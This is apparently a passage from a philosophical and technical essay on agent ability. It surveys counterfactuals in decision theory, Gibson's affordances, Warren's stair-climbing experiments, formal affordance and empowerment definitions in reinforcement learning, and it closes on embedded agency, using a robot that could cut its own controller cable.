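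One remedy is to imagine the same code with one added line that makes the agent take the five in this situation. This change leaves the payoffs alone, and a programmer could make it. But a troll like the one in the bridge problem could punish an agent for containing such an arbitrary exception. The agent would then reject the action because of the odd code it had imagined, even if taking the action for an ordinary reason would have been harmless.

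### No fact about what would have happened

The remaining position, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there are only the program's actions and observations, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. Before the program decides, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out statements such as "if I cooperate, I get 2" and use them to choose. The "if" in these statements is the material conditional of elementary logic. Once the program knows that it has defected, the statement about cooperating is trivially true, because its "if" clause is false, and it gives the program no information.

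The position doesn't require miracles, impossible mathematics or a different programmer. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions already work in roughly this way, so the position shares their problems, including the faulty proofs about the five and the ten and the wrong verdicts on other programs. On this view, a programmer who knows that her program defected can't say that it would have done better by cooperating. She can say that the program would have been right to accept certain statements before it decided, but then she is judging its reasoning, not its move. Two observers who know different amounts about the program may also disagree about which moves were open to it without either being mistaken.

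Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this view. They compare an agent's hypothetical scenarios to notes on scratch paper, and say these need not be possible worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. But they argue that some notes are better than others, since an agent that ignores its copy ends up with less. A nonrealist can agree that some ways of reasoning get better results, but will find it harder to explain why without mentioning what the agent would otherwise have received.

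### One program and its copy

Suppose the program and its copy have both defected, so each has a score of 1. If the program had cooperated, its score would depend on what we allow to vary:

| What varies | The copy would have | The program would have scored | Kind of supposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laws at one point | defected | 0 | counterfactual |
| The value of the function | cooperated | 2 | counterpossible |
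| The code, if both machines got it from one file | cooperated | 2 | counterfactual |
| The code, if two teams wrote it independently | defected | 0 | counterfactual |
| Nothing | no fact | no fact | uncertainty before the decision |

A programmer can check the two answers about the code by experiment. She will get 2 if she edits the common file, installs it on both machines and runs the game again, and 0 if she edits the code on only one machine. When deciding what to change in a program, it is therefore most useful to suppose that its code had been different. She can choose between the two experiments by looking at how the machines got their code.

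While it is deciding, a program can use the fact that its copy will do whatever it does, even if two teams wrote the same code independently. If it supposes that only its own code were different, it discards this fact, which leads it to defect. It keeps the fact if it instead supposes that the function both programs compute had a different output. A proof that "if I cooperate, the copy cooperates" also preserves it. In this case, "the program can score 2" is true if we hold fixed that the two machines compute the same function, but false if we hold fixed the other team's code.

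## Is an affordance a property of the thing, of the agent or of the pair?

The accounts of "can" so far start with what an agent could do, but we can also start with what the table offers the program. Gibson took this approach to animals in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception. He defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes", whether this helps or harms the animal. The edge of a cliff affords both walking along it and falling off.

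What a thing affords depends on the animal's body. A surface affords sitting if it is flat, horizontal, rigid, large enough and about knee-high. A bench that is knee-high for a man may be a seat for him but a barrier for his small daughter. We can give the bench's height in centimeters, but Gibson held that we have to measure an affordance relative to the animal.

Gibson insisted that affordances exist whether or not anyone notices them. Someone who walks into a closed glass door has misperceived it, because it looked like an opening but afforded only a collision. Hedden's options, by contrast, depend on what the agent believes and wants. Gibson was much less clear about whether an affordance belongs to the thing, the agent or the pair. He wrote that it is neither an objective nor a subjective property, "or it is both if you like", and that it "points both ways", to the environment and to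 the observer.

### Climbable stairs and able climbers

The psychologist Michael Turvey and his colleagues proposed in 1981 that affordances are dispositions of things in the environment, as solubility is a disposition of salt. Salt's disposition to dissolve pairs with water's disposition to dissolve it. Turvey's group likewise paired each affordance with a disposition of the animal, which they called an effectivity. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), the affordance "climbable" and the effectivity "ability to climb" together yield climbing.

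In 2003, Anthony Chemero defined affordances as "relations between particular aspects of animals and particular aspects of situations" (quoted in Starzak and Schlicht, *Can affordances be reasons?*, 2023). The relevant aspects of animals are their abilities. On this view, "climbable" is more like "neighboring" than like "rigid", since nothing is neighboring by itself. Thomas Stoffregen also holds a relational view, but he treats affordances as properties of the whole animal-environment system.

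Neither definition makes the affordance a property of the agent alone. Donald Norman, who brought the word into design, came closer to doing so. According to OECS, he understood affordances as a kind of mental representation. On that usage, it seems the glass door would afford walking through to anyone who takes it for an opening, which Gibson wanted to deny.

### An empty building

If climbability is a disposition of the stairs, they seem to keep it when everyone leaves the building, just as salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. If it is a relation between the stairs and a climber, it holds only if both exist. The climber need not be in the building, because a relation can hold at a distance, as a woman is still someone's sister after she moves abroad. But the relation would no longer hold if every animal that can climb stairs died out.

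Turvey's view may have the same consequence. Vetter, in *Perceiving Potentiality*, reads him as assuming that a thing has a disposition only if the disposition's partner exists somewhere, so that salt would not be soluble in a world without water. The stairs would then stop being climbable when the last climber died. Edward Reed, another follower of Gibson, thought that affordances exist before the animals that use them and help to shape how those animals evolve. Gibson himself defined a niche as a set of affordances and allowed that there may be niches no animal has yet occupied.

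The two sides also disagree about whether the right conditions guarantee the action. Turvey thought that dispositions "never fail to be actualized when conjoined with suitable circumstances". Stoffregen objected that this may be true of light passing through a crystal but isn't true of animals, because affordances are what an animal can do, not what it must do. A healthy person at the foot of a low stair can climb it or sit on it, and may do neither. If a match between a thing and an ability were enough to produce the action, she would have to do both at once. Chemero added that abilities can fail even when all the conditions are right.

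The toy program likewise takes only one of the two notes within its reach. Turvey could answer that the suitable circumstances for taking the five include a comparison that favors the five. The five would then be takeable just as salt in a sealed jar is soluble. This answer keeps the guarantee, but only by counting the program's way of choosing as one of the circumstances.

### A key and a door

Vetter thinks the dispute about what has the affordance is largely a matter of emphasis. Her example is a key that can open a particular door. The key and the door have this power together, and neither could have it alone. But we can also credit it to the key, as long as we remember that the key would lose it if a locksmith changed the lock, although nothing about the key itself would be different. If we apply her distinctions to stairs and a climber called Ann, "climbable" has several meanings:

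| What has the affordance | What the affordance is | What has to exist |
|---|---|---|
| The stairs | being such that an animal with suitable legs could climb them | the stairs |
| The stairs | being climbable by some animal or other | the stairs and at least one suitable animal |
| The stairs | being climbable by Ann | the stairs and Ann |
| The stairs and Ann together | being such that she can climb them | the stairs and Ann |

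Vetter places Reed in the top row, Turvey in the second and the relational views in the bottom row. The third row describes the view of the philosopher Andrea Scarantino, who regards affordances as dispositions that involve a particular organism.

The table also helps answer an objection to the relational view. Manuel Heras-Escribano, whose account Starzak and Schlicht favor, argues that relations contain no potentiality. One person's being taller than another involves no potential for anything to happen, whereas an affordance is something an animal may or may not use. He is right about "taller than", but the relation between the key and the door does involve potentiality, because it consists in the key's being able to open the door.

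Stoffregen had a practical reason to include the animal. Suppose Ann learns that some stairs are climbable for anyone whose legs are at least 80 centimeters long. To know whether she can climb them, she also has to know how long her own legs are. An embedded agent has this problem all the time, since it can't take facts about itself for granted. But the argument doesn't favor a relation over a property. As Vetter points out, "climbable by Ann" is a property of the stairs, and it involves Ann just as much as a relation would.

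She seems to be right that it matters little whether we assign the affordance to the stairs alone or to the stairs and Ann together. It matters more whether we consider the abilities of Ann, of some suitable animal or of a whole way of life. The philosophers Erik Rietveld and Julian Kiverstein define affordances by the abilities available in a "form of life", such as a community with a postal system. On their definition, stairs afford climbing in human society even if Ann has broken her leg. That may be useful to an anthropologist, but it doesn't tell Ann whether she can climb the stairs today.

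Psychologists have not settled on one definition of an affordance. Koutamanis (2025) still lists several, and van Dijk (2021) denies that affordances are either properties or relations. He describes them as processes in which the material world invites animals to take part, and says the world continues in a particular way through their participation.

### Short legs, long legs and high stairs

Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) reported three experiments on stair climbing, the first published experiments specifically on affordances. He compared short and tall climbers and varied the height of the riser, the vertical part of a step, relative to the length of their legs. He asked people to judge whether they could climb stairs of various heights, then compared their judgments with a biomechanical model of climbing and with measurements of the energy that climbing takes.

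The model predicted the highest riser that people judged climbable. Tall people accepted higher risers than short people, but the limit was about the same proportion of leg length for both groups. OUHSC's *Climbability*, a university teaching page, gives this critical ratio as 88 percent and explains that Warren calculated leg length as standing height minus sitting height. Someone with 80-centimeter legs would therefore accept risers up to about 70 centimeters, and someone with 95-centimeter legs up to about 84. The riser height that took the least energy to climb also predicted which height people would prefer by sight.

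These results are good evidence that people judge stairs by the fit with their own bodies, and do so accurately. Later experiments, which OECS summarizes, found that people quickly adjust such judgments when their abilities change, and that even young children can judge what other people can do.

But Warren's results fit both definitions. A relational theorist can point out that the critical ratio is already a relation, since it compares a length in the stairs with a length in the climber. A dispositional theorist can answer that each staircase is disposed to be climbed by people with long enough legs, and that the ratio specifies how long is enough. Any judgment Warren collected that counted against one of these descriptions would also count against the other.

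The ratio isn't the affordance either, because it only relates two lengths and would be the same for a person whose legs were paralyzed. Leg length is a good guide to climbing ability among healthy young adults, but researchers who studied older people also had to account for strength and flexibility. The boundary also depends on how a person climbs, since many people could scramble up a 90-centimeter step using their hands.

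Warren's method can locate a precise boundary only after someone has decided how often a person must succeed for an action to count as possible. Franchak and Adolph (2014) complain that researchers define the "critical point", where an action stops being possible, in very different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Some use the extreme of performance, such as the narrowest doorway that a person can get through. If Ann gets over a barrier once in ten attempts, this definition may count it as a barrier she can get over, while a stricter one would not.

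### The ability in the definition

Chemero defines affordances in terms of abilities, and what Turvey calls an effectivity is also an ability. Both definitions therefore raise the question of whether an ability statement is a counterfactual or a claim of possibility. Warren's participants did not need to answer it, because for a healthy person in front of an ordinary staircase, "I would climb it if I tried" and "it is possible for me to climb it" are either both true or both false.

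On Scarantino's counterfactual analysis, a thing affords an action to an organism if, under normal background conditions, the action would happen with some probability once the triggering circumstances occurred. If the triggering circumstance is that the organism tries, the familiar counterexamples apply, and the analysis implies that the red candy affords eating to Larry despite his phobia.

Vetter objects that "would if it tried" is also too strong. A small toy affords grasping even to a clumsy infant who usually fails to get hold of it, so it isn't true that the infant would grasp the toy if it tried. Appealing to what a normal or older infant would do doesn't help, because an affordance is supposed to concern this particular infant. She concludes that an affordance implies only that the action is possible, in the sense that the laws of nature and the make-up of the things involved allow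 it. This kind of possibility comes in degrees, as a champagne glass can break much more easily than a rock, and she allows that an affordance may require more than the lowest degree.

Her infant is much like Susie, the child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. If the toy affords grasping to an infant who usually misses it, the dartboard should afford a bullseye to Susie, at least to a low degree. Yet most people would deny that Susie is able to hit the bullseye. One could say that "affords" is a weaker word than "able", but then Chemero and Turvey could not define affordances by abilities. Or one could set a minimum degree of possibility between the infant's success rate and Susie's, but the result would depend on where one set the minimum.

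For the toy program, the difficulty is which kind of ability the definitions mean, not a low rate of success. If they mean general ability, the table affords the program the five. If they mean specific ability, we have to know whether the program can take this five at these payoffs before we can say what the table affords. So starting with the table doesn't give us an independent way to find the program's options.

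### A postbox without a letter

Gibson developed his idea partly in opposition to the gestalt psychologists, who thought that people see the value of things as directly as their color. Kurt Koffka, one of them, held that a postbox invites people to mail a letter only when they have one to mail. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords mailing letters to anyone who can write them in a community with a postal system. Someone with a letter to mail may feel especially drawn to the postbox, but her need doesn't create the affordance. OECS gives the similar example of an apple, which still affords eating to someone who isn't hungry.

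Other writers do consider the agent's aims. Pan (2026), in *Affordances Theory*, a review for researchers in business and design, says that an object's properties combine with the actor's needs, goals and abilities to shape how the actor can perceive and use it. Maiese (2021), in *Enactivism, the Field of Affordances, and Mental Disorder*, says that whether an affordance solicits action depends on the animal's goals, concerns and social setting as well as its abilities. Psychologists have good reason to study this, because to explain what people do they have to explain why hardly anyone notices that a phone affords throwing across the room or that a chair affords crawling under.

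We can explain this without putting aims into the definition by separating what a situation affords from what it invites. Vetter borrows an example from the philosopher Susanna Siegel, in which a tuft of hair falls over someone's eye during a conversation. The other person may see that she could move it aside, whether or not she feels prompted to. Since a thing can afford an action without prompting anyone to perform it, Vetter treats the affordance as the basic notion.

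This seems the better arrangement for an agent that has to choose. A chess player compares moves to find out which one serves her aims, so her initial list has to include moves that don't. If the table afforded the toy program only what its payoffs favored, it would afford only the ten, and the program would have nothing to compare it with.

It is harder to keep aims out of the abilities in the definition. We can count Larry's phobia as a missing ability, so that the candy doesn't afford him eating, or as a very strong aversion, so that the candy affords eating but doesn't invite it. With people, we often have independent evidence, such as whether a large enough reward would change their behavior. The toy program's single comparison is both its ability and its inclination, so we can't classify it as just one of them.

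## How should affordances be defined in a formal model?

A formal model can separate the toy program's ability from its inclination by listing the possible actions separately from the policy. The table's affordances for the program then depend only on the actions and their results, so taking the five is one of them even though the comparison favors the ten. McCarthy and Hayes made the same separation when they cut an automaton's output lines.

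Definitions of affordances differ mainly in what the modeler has to supply in advance. It helps to ask three questions about each definition. Does it take the list of actions as given? Does it require the agent to know how to get the result? Does it allow for an agent being wrong about an affordance, as in Gibson's example of someone who walks into a glass door?

### Intended and actual results

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of:

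- a set of states, such as positions in a room;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
- a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Normally every action is available in every state. A robot standing against a wall can still "move left", but it stays where it is.

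Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, wanted to be able to say that such an action fails. They add an *intent* for each action, which specifies how likely each next state should be if the action goes as intended. We can write this as I(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). They then measure how far the intent is from what really happens:

*d* = ½ × the sum, over all next states *s*′, of |I(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)|

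This distance is 0 if the intended and real probabilities are the same, and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The modeler chooses a tolerance ε, and the affordances are the state-action pairs for which *d* is at most ε.

This definition does not depend on rewards. In their example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to bed or has an upset stomach, because the agent would end up with coffee whether or not it should want any.

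Suppose a robot is in a room of three by three cells with walls all around. It can move left, right, up or down, and each move has the intent of putting it in the next cell in that direction. (The model also includes the cells just beyond the walls, which the robot never reaches.) In the middle of the room, every move does what it should, so *d* is 0. In the left-hand column, "left" should put the robot beyond the wall but leaves it in place, so *d* is ½ × (1 + 1), or 1. With any tolerance below 1, the number of affordances in each cell is:

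```
2  3  2
3  4  3
2  3  2
```

So 24 of the 36 pairs are affordances. Six of these are for moving left, one for each cell in the middle and right-hand columns.

Now suppose the floor is slippery, so a move works three times in four and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. In the middle of the room, *d* is now ½ × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.3 the robot has the same 24 affordances as before, but with a tolerance of 0.1 it has none. With a tolerance of 1, even walking into a wall is an affordance. The tolerance plays the same role as the minimum degree of possibility that would separate the infant's grasp from Susie's bullseye. Somebody has to choose the tolerance, and the formula gives no guidance on what it should be.

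The definition measures agreement with the intent, which can differ from success. If the intent of "left" beside the left-hand wall were to stay put, pushing against the wall would be an affordance. If an intent allowed for failure half the time, an action that always worked would be at a distance of 0.5 from it and might not count as an affordance. So the definition works sensibly only if someone has written sensible intents. Khetarpal and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that agents might learn their intents from data.

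### What a planner gains and risks

Khetarpal and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the agent's work. An agent that ignores hopeless actions has less to learn and fewer plans to compare. But it may also make worse choices, and they prove limits on how much worse those choices can be.

The simplest case is a planner that trusts the intents completely and uses them in place of the real transition probabilities. If no intent is further than ε from the real result, the planner's policy falls short of the best one by at most

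2εγR / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 1.8. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 18, which tells us nothing, since nobody can lose more than 10.

Their main result is about a planner that learns the transition probabilities from data, but only for the affordances, and treats everything else as impossible. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

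2R / (1 − γ)² × ( 2γε + √( log(2 |AF| |Π| / δ) / 2*n* ) ).

Here *n* is the amount of data, |AF| is the number of affordances, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best given those affordances. The term with ε comes from inaccurate intents. The square-root term comes from limited data and shrinks if there are fewer affordances, because the planner then has fewer policies to tell apart.

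The formula has no term for useful actions that the affordances leave out. With exact intents and unlimited data, it goes to 0 even if the affordances omit the only door and the planner can never leave the room. So the result can hold only if the affordances include everything a good policy needs.

The 2020 experiments were small. On grids 7 to 25 cells wide, where moves failed half the time, planning with affordances was much faster once the grid was wider than about 15 cells. In a 19-by-19-cell maze, a medium-sized set of affordances gave the smallest loss when data was scarce, and larger sets did better as data increased.

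In another experiment, the agent moved freely around a box divided by a wall. Khetarpal and colleagues trained one network to recognize which steps would achieve an intent and another to predict where those steps would lead. They then tested the models on steps longer than any in the training data. For a step away from the wall, only one of five models without affordances made a good prediction, while all five with affordances made reasonable ones. For a step into the wall, a model without affordances might predict that the agent would pass through it. The models with affordances made no prediction, because the first network had ruled the step out.

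### Blocks on a table and buttons on a screen

We usually use "affordance" for something larger than a single small movement. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021) extended the definition to actions that take many steps, under the heading of "temporal abstraction". *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for a robot arm. The arm's actions are ready-made routines such as "pick up the block", and an intent describes a whole course of events. If the robot's hand is next to the block, the routine ends with the block in its grip, so picking up the block is an affordance. If the hand is across the room, the same routine ends with the hand empty, so picking up the block is not an affordance.

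They also define an affordance as robust across a range of tasks if the routine fails to achieve its intent in at most a small share δ of the tasks. Picking up a block with nothing on top of it is robust, whether the job is to build a tower or to clear the table. Putting one block inside another isn't, because it needs a hollow block of the right size. This definition resembles the idea that to have a general ability is to have a specific ability in a suitable share of situations.

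A shortlist of actions can greatly shorten a search. Suppose only one sequence of five actions solves a task. An agent that picks at random from 20 actions at each step needs about 3.2 million attempts on average, while one that picks from a shortlist of four needs about a thousand. But if the shortlist is missing a necessary action, the agent will never succeed, so Khetarpal and colleagues let it occasionally try actions that aren't on it. They prove that an agent can adjust how often it does this without knowing the best rate in advance, with a penalty that grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence.

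In the main experiment, a language model shortlisted the blocks the robot could move and predicted the results of moving them. With three blocks, the search reached a reward after an average of 2.75 simulated attempts. Without the shortlist, it never reached one within the limit of four attempts. These results come from only four runs, and the shortlist didn't reduce the number of calls to the language model, which was about 43 with it and 40 without. With a perfect shortlist, the number of calls fell to about 16. In another test, the planner had a perfect simulator, and mistakes in the affordances alone made the search fail.

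*Cracking the Code of Action* (Cherif, Kondrup and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to software that operates web pages. The agent can perform four kinds of mouse action at each of 1,024 places on the screen, 4,096 actions in all, and nearly all of them are useless. A model that handles both images and text writes a short program that analyses the screen and returns the useful actions. The paper distinguishes the intent "click a tab" from the goal "click Tab 1", so clicking any tab counts as an affordance, and the agent still has to learn which one to click.

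The agent gives a probability of zero to every action the generated program leaves out. The paper reports that this restriction made learning more than ten times as efficient after 1,000 training steps, although the program was already accurate for most of the 23 tasks tested. If the program overlooks the "submit" button, the agent can't press it, however long it trains.

The agent could physically click on a blank part of the page, but the shortlist leaves out this action because it is pointless. The list is therefore closer to what a situation invites than to what Gibson thought a situation affords. People also shift between meanings of "can" in a similar way. McCarthy observes that we often rule out the obviously bad actions first, then say we can do the rest. If someone then mentions an action we ruled out, we may say, "Oh, I could do that, but I really can't, because . . ."

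### Dogs, sticks and parks

The pairs in these models put everything except the action into the state. Gruszczyński, Menchón and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a logic of affordances*, separate the agent from the thing it acts on and the place where it acts. They start from property systems, which consist of a set of things, a set of properties, and a function that gives each thing its properties. A property system is essentially a table, for example with a row for each basketball player and columns for height and agility.

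One approach uses separate tables for actors, objects and environments. An affordance is then a set of triples, each containing an actor, an object and an environment. For example, the set for fetching contains the triple (Robin, this stick, this park) if Robin, a dog, can fetch this stick in this park.

They define operations on such sets, of which two are easy to interpret. For a group of dogs *D* and a group of sticks *S*:

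- possibility(*D*, *S*) is the set of parks where at least one dog in *D* can fetch at least one stick in *S*;
- sufficiency(*D*, *S*) is the set of parks where every dog in *D* can fetch every stick in *S*.

If a park is in the second set, where every dog can fetch every stick, it is also in the first, where some dog can fetch a stick, provided there is at least one dog and one stick. If there are no dogs, every park is trivially in the second set and none is in the first. If every dog can fetch every stick in a park, then every poodle can too. But if some dog can fetch a stick there, it doesn't follow that some poodle can.

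Other operations deal with incomplete information. Suppose two players have the same height and agility in the table, but only one can dunk a basketball because the other has an injured knee. The table alone doesn't distinguish them, so Gruszczyński and colleagues define two approximations of the affordance. The lower one contains a triple only if every triple with the same values in the tables is in the affordance. The upper one contains a triple if at least one triple with those values is in the affordance. Both players are therefore in the upper approximation for dunking, and neither is in the lower one.

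The affordance always contains the lower approximation and is always part of the upper one. So we can infer that a player can dunk if everyone who looks the same in the table can. But if one dog that looks the same as Robin in the table can fetch a stick, we can't infer that Robin can too, unless it is the only other dog that looks the same.

This is a useful way to reason about affordances once we know some of them, but it doesn't explain why a triple belongs to the set, because the set already assumes a meaning for "can". Gruszczyński and colleagues say that they aren't trying to find out what affordances are, and they leave a full logic with axioms to later work. "Some" and "all" range over dogs, sticks and parks, not over the ways an action might turn out. The operations therefore can't explain why someone with a shuffled pack can draw a red or black card but can't draw a red one at will.

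### An egg and a slice of toast

All these definitions specify affordances one action at a time. *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) examines how a whole setting makes an activity easy. A *lifeworld* is an environment described in terms of what agents customarily do there, including where they keep things and what they use them for. A cat and a person may share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, since cupboards and window sills matter to them in different ways. Gibson considered the categories of perception essentially biological, but Agre and Horswill consider them cultural.

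Their main example is Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. An egg in its kitchen goes through a fixed series of states:

```
fresh --break--> broken --beat--> beaten --heat--> cooked --heat--> burnt
```

In each state, only one action will bring the egg closer to being cooked, so the program never has to compare plans for an egg. If the egg isn't cooked yet, the program should do the next step in the series. If it is cooked, the program should leave it alone. If it is burnt, the program can't save it.

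Tools are also easy, because washing a dirty whisk or fork makes it as good as new and changes nothing else. So the program can pick any food it has already started, look up the next step, and wash whatever tools it needs. It doesn't have to store a plan, because the state of the egg determines what to do next.

Suppose a customer also wants buttered toast. The bread has three states (fresh, toasted and buttered) and the egg has five, so there are fifteen combinations. Agre and Horswill prove that the cook doesn't need a separate rule for each combination. If the two jobs use different objects, the cook can switch between them in any order and finish both, as long as neither has to wait forever. Eight rules are therefore enough, one for each state of the egg and one for each state of the bread. The saving grows quickly as more dishes are added.

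The proof assumes that nothing changes while the cook is busy elsewhere. Agre and Horswill admit that it isn't trivial to assume that an agent can always do nothing. An egg on a hot burner keeps cooking while someone butters toast, so a real cook can't switch between the two tasks in just any order. The full simulation does have burners that act by themselves, and in a sample run the program goes back to its omelette three times while making pancakes.

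An ability statement about the cook depends heavily on the kitchen. A policy solves a problem, in their terms, if following it from the starting state eventually leads to a goal. The cook's simple policy solves the problem of making breakfast because eggs have only one next step and forks can be washed. If the kitchen's tools broke after one use, the same policy might no longer work.

### Being at least as free

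We may also want to know how much a situation lets an agent do altogether. McCarthy suggests comparing situations by what a single action can achieve:

*s*₁ is at least as free as *s*₂ if and only if every condition that some single action would bring about from *s*₂ is one that some single action would bring about from *s*₁.

McCarthy gives the example of someone who drives to work instead of cycling so that she can shop on the way home if she wants to. He also notes that people sometimes want fewer choices. They burn their bridges or promise to love each other until death, perhaps because they don't trust their future preferences or because the commitment brings them something now. He says that this part of his theory is less developed than the rest.

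The ordering leaves many situations unranked. Suppose the robot on our grid can stay put as well as move. After one action, it can be in any of five cells if it starts in the middle, and any of three if it starts in a corner. Neither position is at least as free as the other, because from each the robot can stay where it is, and it can't reach that cell from the other position in one action. To get the intuitive result that the middle is at least as free as the corner, we have to describe the results more loosely, for example as "the robot has moved left".

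This definition also counts conditions that the agent can't influence. Suppose it is raining on a prison and dry in the street outside. Whatever the prisoner does, it will be raining a moment later, so by this definition he can "achieve" rain. Someone in the street can't, so the street doesn't count as at least as free as the cell. We could fix this as logicians of agency do, by counting a condition only if at least one available action would leave it false.

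### Counting what actions can change

*Empowerment* is a number that measures how much an agent can influence what it later observes. As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recounts, Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. If *A* is the agent's action and *O* is its next observation, then in a given state:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *A*, of I(*A*; *O*)

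I(*A*; *O*) is the mutual information between the agent's action *A* and its later observation *O*. It measures, in bits, how much someone would learn about the action by seeing the observation. We treat the agent's world as a communication channel from its actions to its later observations, and ask how much information the agent could send through it.

If each action has a definite result, the answer is simply the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains. Suppose the robot on our grid can see which cell it is in. After one action, it can be in this many cells, depending on where it starts:

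```
3  4  3
4  5  4
3  4  3
```

Its empowerment is log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) in the middle, log₂ 4 (2 bits) beside a wall, and log₂ 3 (about 1.58 bits) in a corner, because two of the moves there run into walls and have the same result as staying put.

In the corner, the robot reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits only if it ends up in each of the three cells equally often. If it chose its five actions equally often, it would stay where it was three times in five, and its position would carry only about 1.37 bits.

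Chance reduces empowerment. Suppose an agent has two switches and two lamps. If each switch always lights its own lamp, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If each lights the wrong lamp one time in ten, it has about 0.53 bits, and if each lights either lamp half the time, it has none. Empowerment therefore handles the lucky bullseye rather well. If Susie's darts scatter the same way however she aims, the chance of hitting the bullseye adds nothing to her empowerment.

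Like McCarthy and Hayes's definition, empowerment does not depend on what the agent will actually choose. *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that it measures only how the agent *could* affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the best way of choosing as a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of behavior. At the table with the two notes, the toy program has 1 bit of empowerment if we let its output vary, since it could end up with the five or the ten. If we allow only its own policy, it has 0 bits, because it always ends up with the ten and seeing that result gives no new information.

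The original definition also has a version for several steps, in which the agent fixes the sequence of actions in advance. A later version lets the agent respond to what it observes along the way. The difference is much like the one between canₐ and can_b.

Empowerment can rank any two situations, which McCarthy's ordering often can't, but it does so without regard to what the results are. A prisoner who can set eight lamps in his cell at once to any pattern has 8 bits of empowerment, while someone who can only stay in a room or walk out of the door has 1 bit, even though few people would rather be the prisoner.

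Empowerment also counts only what the agent can observe, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) notes. If our robot went blind, its empowerment would fall to zero although it could still move around. The opposite problem arises if an agent can write directly into the memory that stores its observations, because it could then produce any observation without affecting anything else. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) therefore proposes to count only observations that the agent controls by changing the environment.

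### Knowledge, mistakes and the list of actions

The definitions answer the three questions as follows:

| | Given in advance | Must the agent know how? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended results | actions, intents, tolerance | no | yes |
| Logic of affordances | the affordances themselves | no | yes, if it goes by the tables |
| Lifeworlds | actions and customs | it needs a policy that works | yes, if a custom fails |
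| McCarthy's ordering | actions and conditions | no | only with a second theory of results |
| Empowerment | actions and sensors | only if we use its beliefs | yes, but only as a total |

Most of these definitions require the agent to know little. Lizzie, for example, has one chance to press the right button out of a hundred, and she doesn't know that it is the seventh. Pressing the seventh button with the intent of winning would still lead to winning, so it is an affordance for her. She also has 1 bit of empowerment over whether she wins, since the seventh button wins and the others lose.

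*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes this *objective* empowerment, which uses the real effects of actions, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the effects the agent expects. As far as Lizzie knows, every button has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of winning, so her subjective empowerment over winning is 0 bits. The distinction matches the objective and subjective readings of "can" that Mandelkern and colleagues describe.

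Routines such as "pick up the block" also involve know-how, because an engineer has already built the skill into the action. Lifeworld analysis requires a policy that works, but the agent may need little knowledge to follow it if the setting is helpful. The Toast cook, for example, doesn't know any plans but can cook without them because the state of each egg shows what to do next.

A definition can be used to identify an agent's mistakes about affordances only if it includes both the real affordances and the agent's version of them. Defining affordances by intended results provides both most clearly. Cherif and colleagues count two kinds of mistake separately: actions the program lists that aren't affordances, and affordances it fails to list. However, they compare the program's list with one that people marked by hand, so they measure agreement with those people, not whether each click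 works.

In a lifeworld, mistakes happen when customs fail. Agre and Horswill point out that hospital staff assume a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper. If someone had wrapped a used one, the staff would be wrong about what they could safely do with it, even though their rule had always worked before.

Because empowerment is a single total, comparing the value an agent expects with the value it has can miss a mistake. Suppose our robot is in the middle of the room and hasn't noticed a pane of glass on its left. It expects 2.32 bits of empowerment but has 2, so the comparison shows a mistake. If it knows there is a pane but thinks the pane is on the right, both values are 2 bits, even though the robot is wrong about two of its four moves.

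All of the definitions take the list of actions as given, but they handle false entries well. If we add "fly to the Moon" to the toy program's list, the result doesn't match the intent, so it isn't an affordance. It doesn't increase empowerment either, because the program stays where it is. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) also excludes any sequence of actions that the agent lacks the resources to carry out. In an open space, our robot can normally reach 13 cells in two steps, so its empowerment is about 3.70 bits. If its battery has enough charge for only one move, it can reach five cells, and its empowerment falls back to 2.32 bits.

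If a model's list of actions leaves out a robot's gripper, the robot has no affordances that involve the gripper and gets no empowerment from it, however well the gripper would work. Listing everything that happens in the robot's body would include too much, because its motors also heat up and its gears wear down, and we wouldn't call these things it can choose to do. Somebody therefore has to decide which events count as the agent's actions before any of the definitions applies.

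## Does ability depend on where the line between agent and environment is drawn?

Suppose a robot has to open a safe with a three-digit code. Its controller is a small computer that sends commands to the arm through a cable and stores the code in a file on its disk. If we draw the agent boundary at the cable, the robot looks like a dualistic agent, since commands go out and camera images come in. But the cable, the disk and the controller are physical objects in the same room as the safe.

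The robot's arm can reach its own cable. If it cuts the cable, the controller's later commands will have no effect. The robot could also fit a circuit that makes the arm turn left at noon, whatever the controller sends. The arm's movement at noon would then depend on the earlier decision to fit the circuit, not on the controller's decision at noon. AIXI can't take such possibilities into account. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

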